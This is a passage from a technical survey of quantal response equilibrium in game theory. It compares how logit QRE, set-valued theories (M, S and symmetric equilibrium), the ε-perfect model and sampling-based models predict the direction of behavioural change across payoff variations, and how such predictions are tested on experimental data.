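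A different smooth formula would not solve the problem. Hilbe proved that no rule can depend differentiably on payoffs, ignore duplicates of the opponent's actions and always avoid ranking a strictly dominated action first. In the proof, Column has three copies of one action. Whether Row's payoff is raised slightly against one copy or against two, the distinct actions are the same: the original and the improved version. A rule that ignores duplicates must make the same prediction in both cases, so raising the payoff against the second copy has no effect at the margin. The same is true of every copy, so raising the payoff against all three has no marginal effect either. Raising all three is equivalent to raising one payoff in the original game. The prediction therefore cannot respond to any of Row's payoffs, so in some games the rule must rank a strictly dominated action first.

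One could delete exact duplicate actions before solving the game. Hilbe objects that a tiny change in one payoff makes two such actions distinct, and then there is no clear reason to delete either. An analyst can merge or split actions that people might see as the same and check whether the predicted direction of change stays the same. Experiments with duplicate actions can show how people treat them.

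*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025) relaxes the assumption behind this property, that disturbances are independent across actions. In its model, a player knows the distribution of each action's disturbance but not how the disturbances are related. The player assumes the relationship that makes the expected value of the best option as high as possible, then chooses as in an ordinary disturbance model.

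If each disturbance has a suitable exponential distribution, the choice probabilities are proportional to ηⱼ exp(πⱼ/γ), where γ measures the noise and ηⱼ is a weight for action j. With equal weights, the formula is exactly logit, so every predicted direction stays the same. Unequal weights can account for duplicate actions if the analyst knows which actions are copies. Giving each of two copies half the original action's weight leaves its total probability unchanged.

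Uniform disturbances of width γ change the results more. With two actions, the probability of the first is 1/2 + (π₁ − π₂)/(2γ), cut off at 0 and 1, so players can rule out an action completely. In the original matching pennies game with γ = 10, Row always plays Up once X reaches 27, and raising X further has no effect on either player. The own-payoff effect can therefore be zero, though it is never negative. In the game with the two bonuses, a small t makes Up more likely if γ is above 2 and less likely if γ is below 2, much as in logit QRE.

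Gui and Taşkesen show that their theory, like unrestricted QRE, can fit any behaviour if the analyst is free to choose what players believe about the disturbances. Fixing the distribution of each action's disturbance restores testable predictions.

### Whether λ stays the same when the stakes change

Higher stakes act like a higher λ, so they can move play either way. In matching pennies with X = 9, Row plays Up 70% of the time at λ = 0.25, and doubling the stakes raises this to 77%. But starting from λ = 1, doubling the stakes lowers it from 76% to 68%, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 58%, because Column reacts more strongly.

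Luce choice probabilities do not change in either case, and some evidence supports that prediction. Goeree and colleagues cite Laury and Holt's experiments on individual decisions, in which raising payoffs from several dollars to several hundred did not make choices less variable. A power function also fitted those choices better than logit.

Haile and colleagues collected evidence from games on whether the noise stays fixed. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution of disturbances in first-price auctions and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across games. Like Cason and Reynolds, they suggested that the noise needed to explain the data varies with the scale of payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey, and later Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, found that the best-fitting noise level changed as players gained experience. In McKelvey, Palfrey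 and Weber's asymmetric matching pennies experiments, a single λ for both players did not fit even within a game.

An estimate of λ from one game is therefore a poor guide to the size of an effect in another. Whether it also gets the direction wrong depends on how λ changes. Suppose that in matching pennies, with X at least 1, Row's λ is inversely proportional to the gap between Row's highest and lowest payoffs, so that λ = K/(X + 1). Then λ times Up's advantage is

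K[p − 2(1 − p)/(X + 1)],

which still rises with X if Column's behaviour stays the same. With K = 2 and Column's λ fixed at 1, a rise in X from 1 to 9 takes Up from 50% to 62%, compared with 76% if Row's λ also stays at 1. If Column's λ falls along with Row's, Column avoids Left less strongly, which makes Up more likely still.

So noise that grows in proportion to the payoff range weakens the own-payoff effect but does not reverse it. A reversal requires λ to fall more sharply. When X rises from 9 to 19, for example, Row's payoff range doubles, but the earlier reversal of this comparison required λ to fall to a tenth of its value. An analyst who cannot assume a constant λ can still ask how far it would have to move to change the sign, and whether a change that large is plausible.

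### Letting the game determine λ

*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) rejects a common λ for all games and derives a separate one for each. The idea is that people estimate payoffs more precisely as they gain experience, but only while others' behaviour is stable enough to learn from. The procedure starts at λ = 0 and raises λ in small steps. At each step, players repeatedly make logit responses to each other's latest behaviour until the probabilities settle. λ reaches its limit when they no longer settle, and the equilibrium at that limit is the prediction.

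In matching pennies, the probabilities settle as long as

4λ²(X + 3)q(1 − q)p(1 − p) < 1.

The left-hand side is the feedback term in the denominator of the formula for dq/dX. The table applies Compte's rule to three values of X.

| X | Limit on λ | Up at the limit | Up at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.759 |
| 19 | 0.86 | 0.895 | 0.878 |

Doubling all the payoffs halves the limit on λ and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Compte notes that this invariance agrees with the data of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, and that a fixed λ cannot explain it. Under the rule, behaviour still responds when only X changes, and the own-payoff effect is then slightly larger than at λ = 1.

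Compte also applies the rule to the traveller's dilemma, the centipede game and a game in which people request between 11 and 20 units of money, and finds predictions close to the data without estimating a noise parameter. One variant of the money-request game fits only after Compte allows some players to ignore strategy and ask for 20.

The rule's weakness is that its prediction depends on the assumed speed of adjustment. Compte acknowledges that slower adjustment would make play more stable and move the prediction towards Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with X = 9, if players move only a tenth of the way towards their logit response each time, precision can rise to about 3.4 before play becomes unstable. The predicted probability of Up then drops from 78% to 61%. As the steps shrink further, it approaches 50% and the own-payoff effect vanishes. The rule replaces an assumption about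 λ with one about learning, which may be easier to check in an experiment with many rounds.

### Players who see only a few choices

In QRE, players know the true probabilities of their opponents' actions. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines logit choice with limited information. Each player sees the actions of k randomly drawn opponents, calculates each action's payoff against that sample, and applies the logit formula to those payoffs. As k grows, the model approaches ordinary logit QRE.

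Small samples add noise and also systematically favour some actions over others. Osawa shows that, for large k, the equilibrium is close to a logit equilibrium of a game with payoffs altered in two ways. The first, a variance premium, favours actions whose estimated payoffs relative to the alternatives vary more from sample to sample. With two actions, it favours the less likely one, because an unlikely action gains more probability from a sample that overstates its relative payoff than it loses from one that understates it by the same amount. The second, a curvature premium, arises only when payoffs are a nonlinear function of the population's behaviour.

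When each player sees a single opponent, Osawa proves that there is only one equilibrium and that play reaches it from any starting point. This settles the direction in the two-player effort game, where logit QRE with λ = 6 left it open. Let A be the probability of high effort after seeing high effort, and B the probability after seeing low effort. In equilibrium the overall share of high effort is

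p = B / (1 − A + B),

where A = Λ(λ(1 − c)) and B = Λ(−λc). Both A and B fall as the cost rises, so p must fall too. At λ = 6, raising c from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the share from 64% to 36%, whatever the group's history. Osawa (2025), in *Equilibrium Distortion with Dual Noise*, gives the corresponding formula for a general coordination game with two actions.

Sampling can also reverse a direction. Osawa's model has one population of players, but it extends naturally to matching pennies with separate Row and Column populations. In the original game, raising X still makes Up more likely, although with one observation and λ = 1 the rise from X = 1 to X = 9 is only from 50% to 54%. In the game where both players receive a bonus of t, the answer changes:

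| λ | Up when t = 1: logit QRE | Up when t = 1: one observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 48.9% | 50.4% |
| 3 | 43.2% | just above 50% |

With one observation, the probability of Up is above a half for every positive t and every positive λ, so the bonus never makes Up less likely. In logit QRE, Column's response to small changes in Row's behaviour keeps growing with λ, which eventually reverses the effect. A player who sees only one opponent cannot detect small changes, so Column's average response to them stays limited however large λ is.

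At λ = 3 the two models differ by about seven percentage points, which an experiment of ordinary size could detect. The amount of information people receive between rounds may therefore matter as much to the predicted direction as the payoffs do. An experimenter could vary this information by showing some groups only one past choice and others all of them.

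## Getting a direction of change from a set of predictions

An analyst can work out every outcome that some regular response function could produce in a game. This gives a set of predictions for each game without assuming a particular noise formula or value of λ. Comparing the sets for two games sometimes shows a direction of change, but often the sets overlap too much to establish one.

### Every regular QRE of one game

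In a single two-action game, the four axioms of regular QRE require only that each player choose the action with the higher expected payoff more often than the other. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, explain that responsiveness adds no further restriction because one game gives only one point on each player's response function.

In matching pennies, let q be the probability that Row plays Up and p the probability that Column plays Left. Up pays more than Down when p is above 2/(X + 3), and Left pays more than Right when q is below 1/2. Suppose X is above 1 and q is below 1/2. Column then plays Left more than half the time, which makes Up the better action, so Row plays Up more than half the time. This contradicts the assumption, so q is at least 1/2. It follows that p is at most 1/2, and p is also at least 2/(X + 3), because otherwise Down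 would be better. When X is below 1, the same reasoning puts q below 1/2.

| X | Up (q) | Left (p) | Share of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | a single point |
| 4 | 1/2 to 1 | 2/7 to 1/2 | 10.7% |
| 9 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/6 to 1/2 | 16.7% |

The last column gives the size of each set as a share of all combinations of q and p. Goeree and colleagues derived the general formula for X of at least 1, (X − 1)/(4X + 12), which is always less than a quarter. So the theory excludes most combinations even when the analyst knows nothing about the noise.

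When X rises from 0 to 9, the probability of Up rises from below one half to above it, and the probability of Left falls from above one half to below it. This is true even if the players respond to payoffs quite differently in the two games, as long as their response functions are regular in both.

The sets alone do not give a direction of change when X rises from 4 to 9, because the set for X = 4 lies entirely inside the set for X = 9. For example, Row could play Up 90% of the time and Column could play Left 30% of the time at X = 4, and these figures could be 60% and 40% at X = 9. Each outcome is a regular QRE of its game, but Up becomes less common, which Proposition 4 rules out for any fixed regular response functions.

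Goeree and colleagues also showed that logit alone can reach every point inside the X = 9 rectangle if the two players may have different values of λ. Row's value is then

λ = ln[q/(1 − q)] / [(X + 3)p − 2],

and a similar formula gives Column's. In the example, Row's λ is 22 at X = 4 and 0.14 at X = 9. A researcher who estimates λ separately for each player and each treatment is therefore working with the whole rectangle.

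Goeree and Holt's three treatments correspond to X = −0.8, 1 and 13, which lie below, at and above the point where the sets separate. The sets alone therefore predict the direction of change Goeree and Holt observed. Their experiment supports the idea that people choose better actions more often, but it does not test whether people keep the same response function when payoffs change. Testing that requires two treatments on the same side of X = 1.

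### Theories of sets

Several theories are built to predict sets. *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2021) pairs a set of choices with a set of beliefs. Each player more often chooses actions that have higher expected payoffs under the player's own beliefs. The beliefs need not be correct, but they must give the player's actions the same payoff ranking as the opponent's actual behaviour does. Goeree and Louis call this consequential unbiasedness, and argue that players need not revise a mistaken belief if doing so would leave their choices unchanged.

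At X = 9 the M equilibrium choice set is the rectangle in the table, including its edges. The belief set is larger. Row may assign Left any probability above 1/6, so Row could expect Left 90% of the time even though Column plays it at most half the time. Column may assign Up any probability above 1/2.

Some biases are still too large for M equilibrium. In Friedman and Ward's game with X = 40, Column players' beliefs ranked the two actions wrongly, which M equilibrium does not allow.

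Goeree and Louis proved that the M equilibrium choice sets of a game contain all its regular QRE. Friedman and Mauersberger describe the two collections as the same except for boundary points. The sets shrink quickly as games get larger. In games with three players and three actions each, no M equilibrium choice set covers more than half a percent of the possible outcomes.

However, the sets can be very wide in simple games. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) gives the example of a choice between $10 and nothing. M equilibrium is consistent with people taking the $10 anywhere from half the time to always. The range is the same for a prize of one cent, so M equilibrium cannot predict that people take a larger prize more often.

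S equilibrium narrows the range with a parameter ε between 0 and 1. Every action with a lower payoff than the best one must have a probability below ε times that of the most common action. Beliefs only have to be right about which action is best, not about how the others rank. With two actions, the worse one must have a probability below ε/(1 + ε), which is 1/3 when ε is 1/2. At X = 9 and ε = 1/2, Row therefore plays Up more than 2/3 of the time, and Column plays Left between 1/6 and 1/3 of the time. As ε approaches 1, the set grows to fill the regular QRE rectangle.

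With three actions, S equilibrium can allow outcomes that M equilibrium excludes. Suppose a player's actions pay 3, 2 and 1 on average, and the player chooses them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. S equilibrium allows these frequencies when ε is above 1/2, because the best action is the most common, but M equilibrium excludes them because the player chooses the worst action more often than the middle one.

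Friedman and Mauersberger narrow the regular set differently. Their symmetric QRE keeps the four axioms and adds three more: players with the same number of actions use the same response function, only payoff differences matter, and action labels have no effect. In a two-action game, a player who faces a larger payoff difference must therefore choose the better action more often than a player who faces a smaller one.

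At X = 9, Up's advantage for Row is 12p − 2 and Right's advantage for Column is 4q − 2. Requiring the player with the larger advantage to choose the better action more often cuts the set from 16.7% to 9.7% of all outcomes at X = 9, and from 10.7% to 3.4% at X = 4.

At X = 9, the remaining set consists of two regions that touch only at the point q = 3/4, p = 1/4, where both advantages equal 1. One region contains random play and the other contains the Nash equilibrium, so any symmetric QRE model that traces a continuous path between them must pass through this point, whatever the shape of its noise. Logit reaches it at λ = ln 3, or about 1.1.

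Every logit QRE with a common λ is a symmetric QRE, and every symmetric QRE is a regular QRE. Goeree and García-Pola proved that every regular QRE also belongs to an S equilibrium choice set for some ε. For a fixed ε, the regular QRE and the S equilibrium choice sets need not contain one another. Symmetric QRE excludes the Luce rule because that rule depends on payoff ratios, but Friedman and Mauersberger define a parallel version of symmetric QRE for such rules.

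### Why comparing sets can mislead

Symmetry makes the sets smaller but does not separate the set for X = 4 from the set for X = 9. Suppose Column plays Left 45% of the time in both games, while Row plays Up 75% of the time at X = 4 and 60% at X = 9. Both outcomes are symmetric QRE. But Row chooses Up less often at X = 9 even though its payoff advantage is larger there (3.4 rather than 1.15), so no single response function of the payoff difference could produce both choices.

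If ε stays fixed, S equilibrium predicts the direction of change in some comparisons. At ε = 1/2 and X = 2, the only S equilibrium outcome is the Nash equilibrium, in which Row plays Up half the time. At X = 4, Row plays Up more than 2/3 of the time, setting aside lower-dimensional sets, which Goeree and García-Pola consider empirically irrelevant. S equilibrium therefore predicts that Row plays Up more often when X rises from 2 to 4, but it still gives no clear direction when X rises from 4 to 9.

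When the sets overlap, comparing their edges or midpoints instead is risky, as the two-player effort game shows. High effort is the better choice when the other player chooses it with probability above its cost c. The regular QRE sets below include only outcomes in which both players have the same probability p of high effort.

| c | Low-effort part | High-effort part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.50 to 1 |
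| 0.55 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.55 to 1 |

When the cost rises, the midpoints of both parts rise by 0.025, even though effort falls on both stable branches of logit QRE, as one would expect. The midpoints rise because a higher cost makes low effort the better choice against a wider range of behaviour, so the low-effort part extends further up and the high-effort part loses its lowest outcomes. These changes describe which outcomes are possible in each game, not how a given group would move between them.

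An overlap between predicted sets can also make a theory look more successful than it is. In *M Equilibrium*, an earlier version of their paper, Goeree and Louis (2018) ran five variants of matching pennies. Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k reasoning each predict no change in behaviour across the variants, but people's choices differed significantly. M equilibrium is consistent with those differences because its predicted set includes the different choices, but that does not mean it predicted the direction of change.

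### Restoring the link between two games

The separate sets of outcomes for the two games leave out the assumption that players use the same response function in both. One can restore this assumption without choosing a formula by solving both games with each regular response function and recording the pair of outcomes. By Proposition 4, the outcome changes in the same direction in every pair, so the whole set of models predicts that direction, even though it cannot be determined from the separate sets.

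A fixed response function also limits how much Column's play can change. As X rises, p falls, so Down's expected payoff, 1 − 2p, rises. If Up's expected payoff, (X + 1)p − 1, did not rise too, responsiveness would require Row to play Up less, which contradicts Proposition 4. So (X + 1)p must rise. When X goes from 4 to 9, X + 1 doubles, so Column must still play Left more than half as often as before.

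We can see how much this adds by pairing every outcome in the X = 4 rectangle with every outcome in the X = 9 rectangle. Up rises in half of these pairs, but only 29% of them satisfy all the conditions, which are that Up rises and Left falls by less than half.

Friedman and Mauersberger prove a general version for symmetric QRE in any collection of two-action games. A set of outcomes, one for each game, is consistent with a single response function if each outcome is a regular QRE of its own game and the ranking of all players in all the games by the payoff difference they face matches their ranking by how often they choose their better action.

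They apply this to two games. Row gets 4 for the favoured match in the first game and 9 in the second, and in both games gets 1 for the other match and nothing otherwise. The games are equivalent to those with X = 7 and X = 17. Up must be more common in the second game than in the first, and Left must be less common but more than half as common as in the first. These conditions are in addition to those that symmetric QRE imposes within each game. Friedman similarly separates restrictions within a game from restrictions across games when the noise is in beliefs.

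### Is logit just one slice?

One objection to set-valued theories is that they offer no comparative statics, whereas logit QRE has a record of predicting the right direction of change. Goeree and García-Pola call this distinction "superficial". In their view, logit predicts a direction only because it is "simply a slice of some infinite-dimensional function space", meaning one family of regular response functions among many. A slice of a set-valued theory will also predict a direction.

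The slice they propose is the ε-perfect model. It is based on Selten's idea, from 1975, that players sometimes choose the wrong action by accident. Goeree and García-Pola proved that the S equilibrium choice sets for all values of ε together make up the Nash equilibria of games in which each action has some minimum probability. These minimums may differ between players and actions. The ε-perfect model uses a single number for all of them. A player with K actions must give each one a probability of at least

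ε / [1 + (K − 1)ε],

and puts all the remaining probability on the best action, or divides it among the best actions if there is a tie. At ε = 1 play is random, and at ε = 0 it is Nash equilibrium.

To test the argument, let ε be 1/6, about the value that Goeree and García-Pola estimated for S equilibrium from thirteen other games. In matching pennies, every probability then lies between 1/7 and 6/7. When X is between −2/3 and 11, Column can keep Row indifferent, and Row plays Up half the time, as in Nash equilibrium. When X is above 11, Column would have to play Left less than 1/7 of the time to keep Row indifferent, which the model does not allow. Up is then always better, so Row plays it 6/7 of the time. When X is below −2/3, Down is always better, so Row plays Up 1/7 of the time.

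The model therefore gives the following predictions for Goeree and Holt's treatments.

| Row's payoff at (Up, Left) | Up: ε-perfect | Up: observed | Left: ε-perfect | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 14% | 8% | 86% | 80% |
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 86% | 96% | 14% | 16% |

Every direction is right, so Goeree and García-Pola have a good point that a model unrelated to logit can predict the own-payoff effect once the analyst fixes its parameter. More generally, the two steps are at X = 2ε − 1 and X = 2/ε − 1, and Up never becomes less common as X rises. But the model predicts both changes only if ε is above 1/7. If ε is between 1/10 and 1/7, only the treatment with 44 moves Row away from a half, and if ε is below 1/10, neither treatment does.

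The ε-perfect model, like logit, requires its parameter to be the same in both games. If ε is 1/4 at X = 9 and 1/20 at X = 19, Up falls from 80% to 50%. Goeree and García-Pola expect trembles to depend on how hard it is to identify the best action in a game, and their separate estimates of ε for this model range from 0.027 to 0.370 across the thirteen games. In matching pennies, that range would put the upper step anywhere from X = 4.4 to X = 73. Anyone using the model to predict a direction therefore has to argue that the payoff change doesn't affect how hard the best action is to identify.

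### Smooth responses and steps

Players in logit QRE react to the size of a payoff difference, while in the ε-perfect model they react only to its sign, as in Nash equilibrium. Trembles change the prediction by limiting the feedback effect. Up to X = 11, Column's reaction cancels the whole direct effect. Once Column plays Left with the minimum probability, Column cannot react further to offset the higher prize.

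| X | Up: logit, λ = 1 | Up: ε-perfect, ε = 1/6 | Left: logit, λ = 1 | Left: ε-perfect, ε = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0.286 |
| 9 | 0.759 | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.167 |
| 13 | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.219 | 0.143 |
| 19 | 0.878 | 0.857 | 0.181 | 0.143 |

An experiment with X = 4 and X = 9 would distinguish the two models, because logit predicts a rise of 12 percentage points in how often Row plays Up and the ε-perfect model predicts no change. Even if some Row players tremble more than others, the average response in the ε-perfect model still jumps at the point of indifference, because each player reacts only to which action is better.

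Friedman and Ward's data give the steps some support. In their payoffs, the ε-perfect model with ε = 1/6 predicts that Row plays Up half the time for every X from 5 to 80. Before anyone stated beliefs, Row's frequency of Up stayed between 40% and 51% over that range, with no sign of the steady rise that logit predicts. However, Nash equilibrium also predicts this flat stretch. At X = 1 and X = 2, Row played Up more than twice as often as the ε-perfect model's prediction of 14%.

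Because the model responds in steps, it is insensitive in games with a clearly better action. In the two-shop example, opening remains unprofitable when θ rises from 0 to 0.8, so at ε = 1/6 each shop opens 1/7 of the time before and after the change. Under logit with λ = 1, the same change made opening more than twice as common. Che and colleagues' theorem about minimum probabilities in supermodular games still applies, so the lowest and highest equilibria cannot move in the wrong direction, though they may stay the same.

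Like logit, the ε-perfect model depends on how the experimenter lists the actions. At ε = 1/6, a player chooses the best action 86% of the time when there are two actions, but less than 5% of the time when there are 121, the number of possible claims in the traveller's dilemma.

Goeree and Louis use another slice, μ equilibrium, in *Online Appendices B–G for M Equilibrium*. In this slice, probabilities depend on the rank of each action's payoff. With three actions and no ties, the probabilities are proportional to 1, ε and ε², from best to worst. With two actions, this is the ε-perfect model. In one of their three-action games, logit has one equilibrium at every λ. Their formulas for μ equilibrium give three equilibria at ε = 0.3, two in which players choose the second action 72% of the time and one in which they choose the third action 72% of the time. So the choice of slice can also affect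 whether one has to select an equilibrium before predicting a direction.

Goeree and García-Pola prefer the ε-perfect model to logit partly because it fits their experiments better. They also point out that it can be solved exactly, as the simple formulas for the two steps show. Their last reason is that its predictions do not require correct beliefs. This is true at X = 19, where Row only has to believe that Left has a probability above 1/11. But between the two steps, the model requires beliefs as accurate as those in QRE, because the players must stay exactly indifferent. At X = 9 and ε = 1/6, Row must believe that Left has a probability of exactly 1/6, and Column must believe that Row plays Up exactly half the time.

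### When the slices predict opposite directions

In the original matching pennies game, logit and the ε-perfect model never contradict each other about the direction of change if their parameters stay fixed. They do contradict each other in the game where Row gains t at (Up, Left) and Column gains t at (Up, Right).

| t | Up: logit, λ = 0.5 | Up: ε-perfect, ε = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
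| 1 | 0.517 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.511 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.465 | 0.167 |
| 12 | 0.421 | 0.857 |

When t rises from 0 to 1, logit predicts that Up becomes slightly more common, while the ε-perfect model predicts that it becomes clearly less common. When t rises from 8 to 12, the two models again predict opposite changes. Until t reaches 10, the ε-perfect model makes the same prediction as Nash equilibrium. Above 10, Column still plays Left by accident 1/7 of the time, and Row's prize is large enough that this makes Up the better action.

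The regular QRE set shows which part of the prediction depends on the slice. At t = 0, its only outcome has both players choosing each action half the time. At t = 1, the set has two parts. In one, Row plays Up more than half the time and Column plays Left between 40% and 50% of the time. In the other, Row plays Up between 40% and 50% of the time and Column plays Left less than 40% of the time. Up can therefore become more or less common, and predicting either direction relies on a particular response function. But Left becomes less common in both parts, so that prediction holds for every regular response function, even if players use a different one in each game.

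## Testing a predicted direction on data

A successful prediction supports a model more when the model could have fitted fewer other outcomes. QRE without restrictions on the disturbances can fit every outcome.

### Fitting a single game

Haile and colleagues proved in their Theorem 1 that, in any game with finitely many players and actions, any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability is a QRE for some distribution of the disturbances. The result holds even if the disturbances on a player's actions must be independent, or if they may be related but must all have the same distribution.

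If Row plays Up 20% of the time and Column plays Left 60% of the time in matching pennies with X = 9, Up's expected payoff is 5.2 higher than Down's. Row then chooses the worse action four times out of five, which cannot happen in a regular QRE. It can happen if Down's payoff has a disturbance of +6 with probability 0.8 and −24 with probability 0.2, which averages zero, and Up's has a disturbance of +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. When Down's disturbance is +6, Row always chooses Down, because 6 exceeds the payoff gap by 0.8 and Up's disturbance adds at most 0.5. When Down's disturbance is −24, Row always chooses Up. Row therefore plays Down exactly 80% of the time.

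The same method works for Column, who earns 1.2 more from Left than from Right. If Right has a disturbance of +1.5 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, and Left's disturbance is tiny, Column plays Right 40% of the time. Each player is now responding to the other's actual behaviour, so the outcome is a QRE. (QRE requires continuous disturbances, but Haile and colleagues show that narrow bell curves can replace the separate values.)

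The disturbances to Row's two actions have the same distribution if Up's is uniformly distributed between −15 and 15 and Down's is 6 higher, minus 30 whenever that would exceed 15. Down's disturbance is then 6 above Up's 80% of the time and 24 below it otherwise, so Row again plays Down 80% of the time.

The theorem does not cover logit QRE, whose disturbances are independent and identically distributed. With one λ for both players, the logit outcomes of a game generally form one or more curves, and at X = 9 Row plays Up at least half the time in all of them. But in some games those curves rule out little that matters. Haile and colleagues give an example from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper, with these payoffs for Row and the opposite payoffs for Column.

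| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| A2 | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

At λ = 0.5, Row plays A1 31% of the time, A2 3% and A3 65%. At λ = 2, the figures are 4%, 3% and 93%. Logit can therefore match almost any split between A1 and A3 in which A3 is more common, depending on the λ chosen. A good fit shows little more than people's tendency to avoid A2 and prefer A3 to A1. Haile and colleagues recommend working out the range of possible logit outcomes for a game before interpreting the fit.

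### Refitting λ in each treatment

Theorem 1 also implies that QRE can fit any change between two games if the disturbances may have a different distribution in each. Refitting λ allows less flexibility, but in matching pennies it was enough to change the prediction from a rise to a fall when X went from 9 to 19.

Refitting λ can change the predicted choice probabilities even when the payoffs stay the same. In one of Ochs's games, Row received 4 at (Up, Left) and 1 at (Down, Right), while Column received 1 for a mismatch. The incentives are those of matching pennies with X = 7 and every payoff halved. McKelvey and Palfrey divided the 52 rounds into four blocks and estimated λ for each. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, reproduced those estimates and compared them with estimates from a second method. In the table, each pair gives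 the probabilities of Up and Left, and λ is in McKelvey and Palfrey's adjusted payoff units.

| Rounds | Observed | λ: equilibrium method | Fitted | λ: plug-in method | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 1.86 | 0.615, 0.383 | 1.01 | 0.557, 0.485 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 1.57 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.52 | 0.601, 0.439 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 3.31 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.34 | 0.617, 0.383 |
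| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | ∞ | 0.500, 0.200 | 0 | 0.500, 0.500 |

The equilibrium method finds the logit equilibrium of the game that makes the data most likely. The plug-in method calculates each action's expected payoff from the opponents' observed choices, treats those payoffs as fixed, and finds the λ whose logit responses fit best. It is popular because it doesn't require solving for an equilibrium. If the observed frequencies are exactly a logit QRE, the two methods agree.

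The two methods give opposite estimates for the last block. Row's average payoff was 1.14 from Up and 0.72 from Down, yet Row chose Up less than half the time. Column's average payoff was 0.55 from Left and 0.46 from Right, yet Column mostly chose Right. Because both players favoured their worse action, the plug-in method estimates that they did not respond to payoffs at all, which in the logit model means choosing each action with equal probability. The equilibrium method picks the logit equilibrium closest to the observed frequencies, which here is the Nash equilibrium. The block has only four rounds, so neither estimate deserves much weight.

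Between the last two blocks, the equilibrium method's fitted probability of Up falls from 61% to 50%, although the payoffs are the same. If Ochs had changed a payoff after round 48, a researcher who refitted λ could have counted that fall as a success for QRE's comparative statics. A test of direction therefore needs the same λ for both treatments. The researcher also has to solve for the equilibria, because the plug-in method uses the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict.

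### Testing responses across games

Haile and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a test that assumes invariance but no particular formula for the noise. For one player in two games with the same actions, the test uses the opponents' observed play to calculate each action's expected payoff in both games. It then ranks the actions by how much their expected payoffs rose from the first game to the second, largest gain first. Under QRE, the total probability of the top action, of the top two, and so on down the list must be at least as high in the second game as in the first.

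The reasoning resembles the first step of Schmutzler's proof. If a player picked one of the top two actions in the old game, then with the same draw of the disturbances, one of those two must be the best choice in the new game, because both gained at least as much as every action below them. With two actions, the test only checks whether an action becomes more common when its payoff advantage grows.

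A weaker form of invariance is enough when only the opponent's payoffs change. In matching pennies, X does not enter Column's payoffs, so a test of Column's behaviour requires only that Column's disturbances do not depend on Row's payoffs. This can hold even if noise grows with a player's own stakes.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned a related condition, cyclic monotonicity, into a formal statistical test. For two games it states that

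Σⱼ (π′ⱼ − πⱼ)(P′ⱼ − Pⱼ) ≥ 0,

where πⱼ and Pⱼ are action j's expected payoff and probability in the old game, and π′ⱼ and P′ⱼ are those in the new one. Probability must on balance move towards the actions whose payoffs rose most.

The condition comes from the expected value of the player's best option, including disturbances. If action j's payoff rises slightly, this value rises by that amount times Pⱼ, because the player benefits only when choosing j. The choice probabilities are therefore the slopes of the value function. That function is convex because it is an average of maximums, and the slope of a convex function never falls in the direction of movement. Three or more games add further inequalities, one for each cycle through a set of games. If players have only two actions, comparing the games in pairs is enough.

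For a single pair of games, Theorem 2 is the stricter test. Suppose the expected payoffs of three actions rise by 2, 1 and 0, and their probabilities change by +0.3, −0.4 and +0.1. The sum above is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.2, so cyclic monotonicity holds. But the third action became more common even though its expected payoff fell relative to both of the others, which Theorem 2 rules out. (This is a counterexample to Melo and colleagues' Proposition 2, which states that cyclic monotonicity for two games implies the condition in Theorem 2.) Cyclic monotonicity over three or more games, however, can reveal violations that its pairwise version misses.

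### A right direction with wrong responses

Melo and colleagues ran their test on 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, who played card-matching games with three actions: 1, 2 and Joker. The game had four versions, which differed only in Row's payoffs. The students met a new random opponent each round and played both roles. The test combines 20 inequalities for each role and rejects QRE if the violations add up to more than a critical value.

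| Data from all students | Test statistic | Critical value (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles | 68.2 | 30.0 |
| Row | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| Column | 0.0 | 6.8 |

All the violations come from Row, the player whose own payoffs changed. Allowing for risk aversion did not change these results. Melo and colleagues also tested each student separately, using the student's own choices in the other role in place of the opponent's, and rejected QRE for 29 of the 96.

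They take the individual results as a sign that people differ. But if the same people play every game, differences in their noise cannot produce a violation by themselves, because a mixture of noise distributions is itself a noise distribution. Here the groups did vary from game to game, because each session used a different selection of games. The individual tests are also weak, because in two of the three sessions each student played only two of the four games, which leaves one comparison for each role.

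In the basic game, each of Row's actions pays 30 against one of Column's actions and 10 against the other two. The fourth version raises Row's payoff from 10 to 20 when both players choose 1. Weighting the payoffs by the published frequencies of Column's observed choices gives the following expected payoffs for Row.

| Row's action | Basic game: expected payoff | Basic game: chosen | Fourth version: expected payoff | Fourth version: chosen |
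|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 27% | 17.8 | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 35% | 19.7 | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 38% | 17.3 | 31% |

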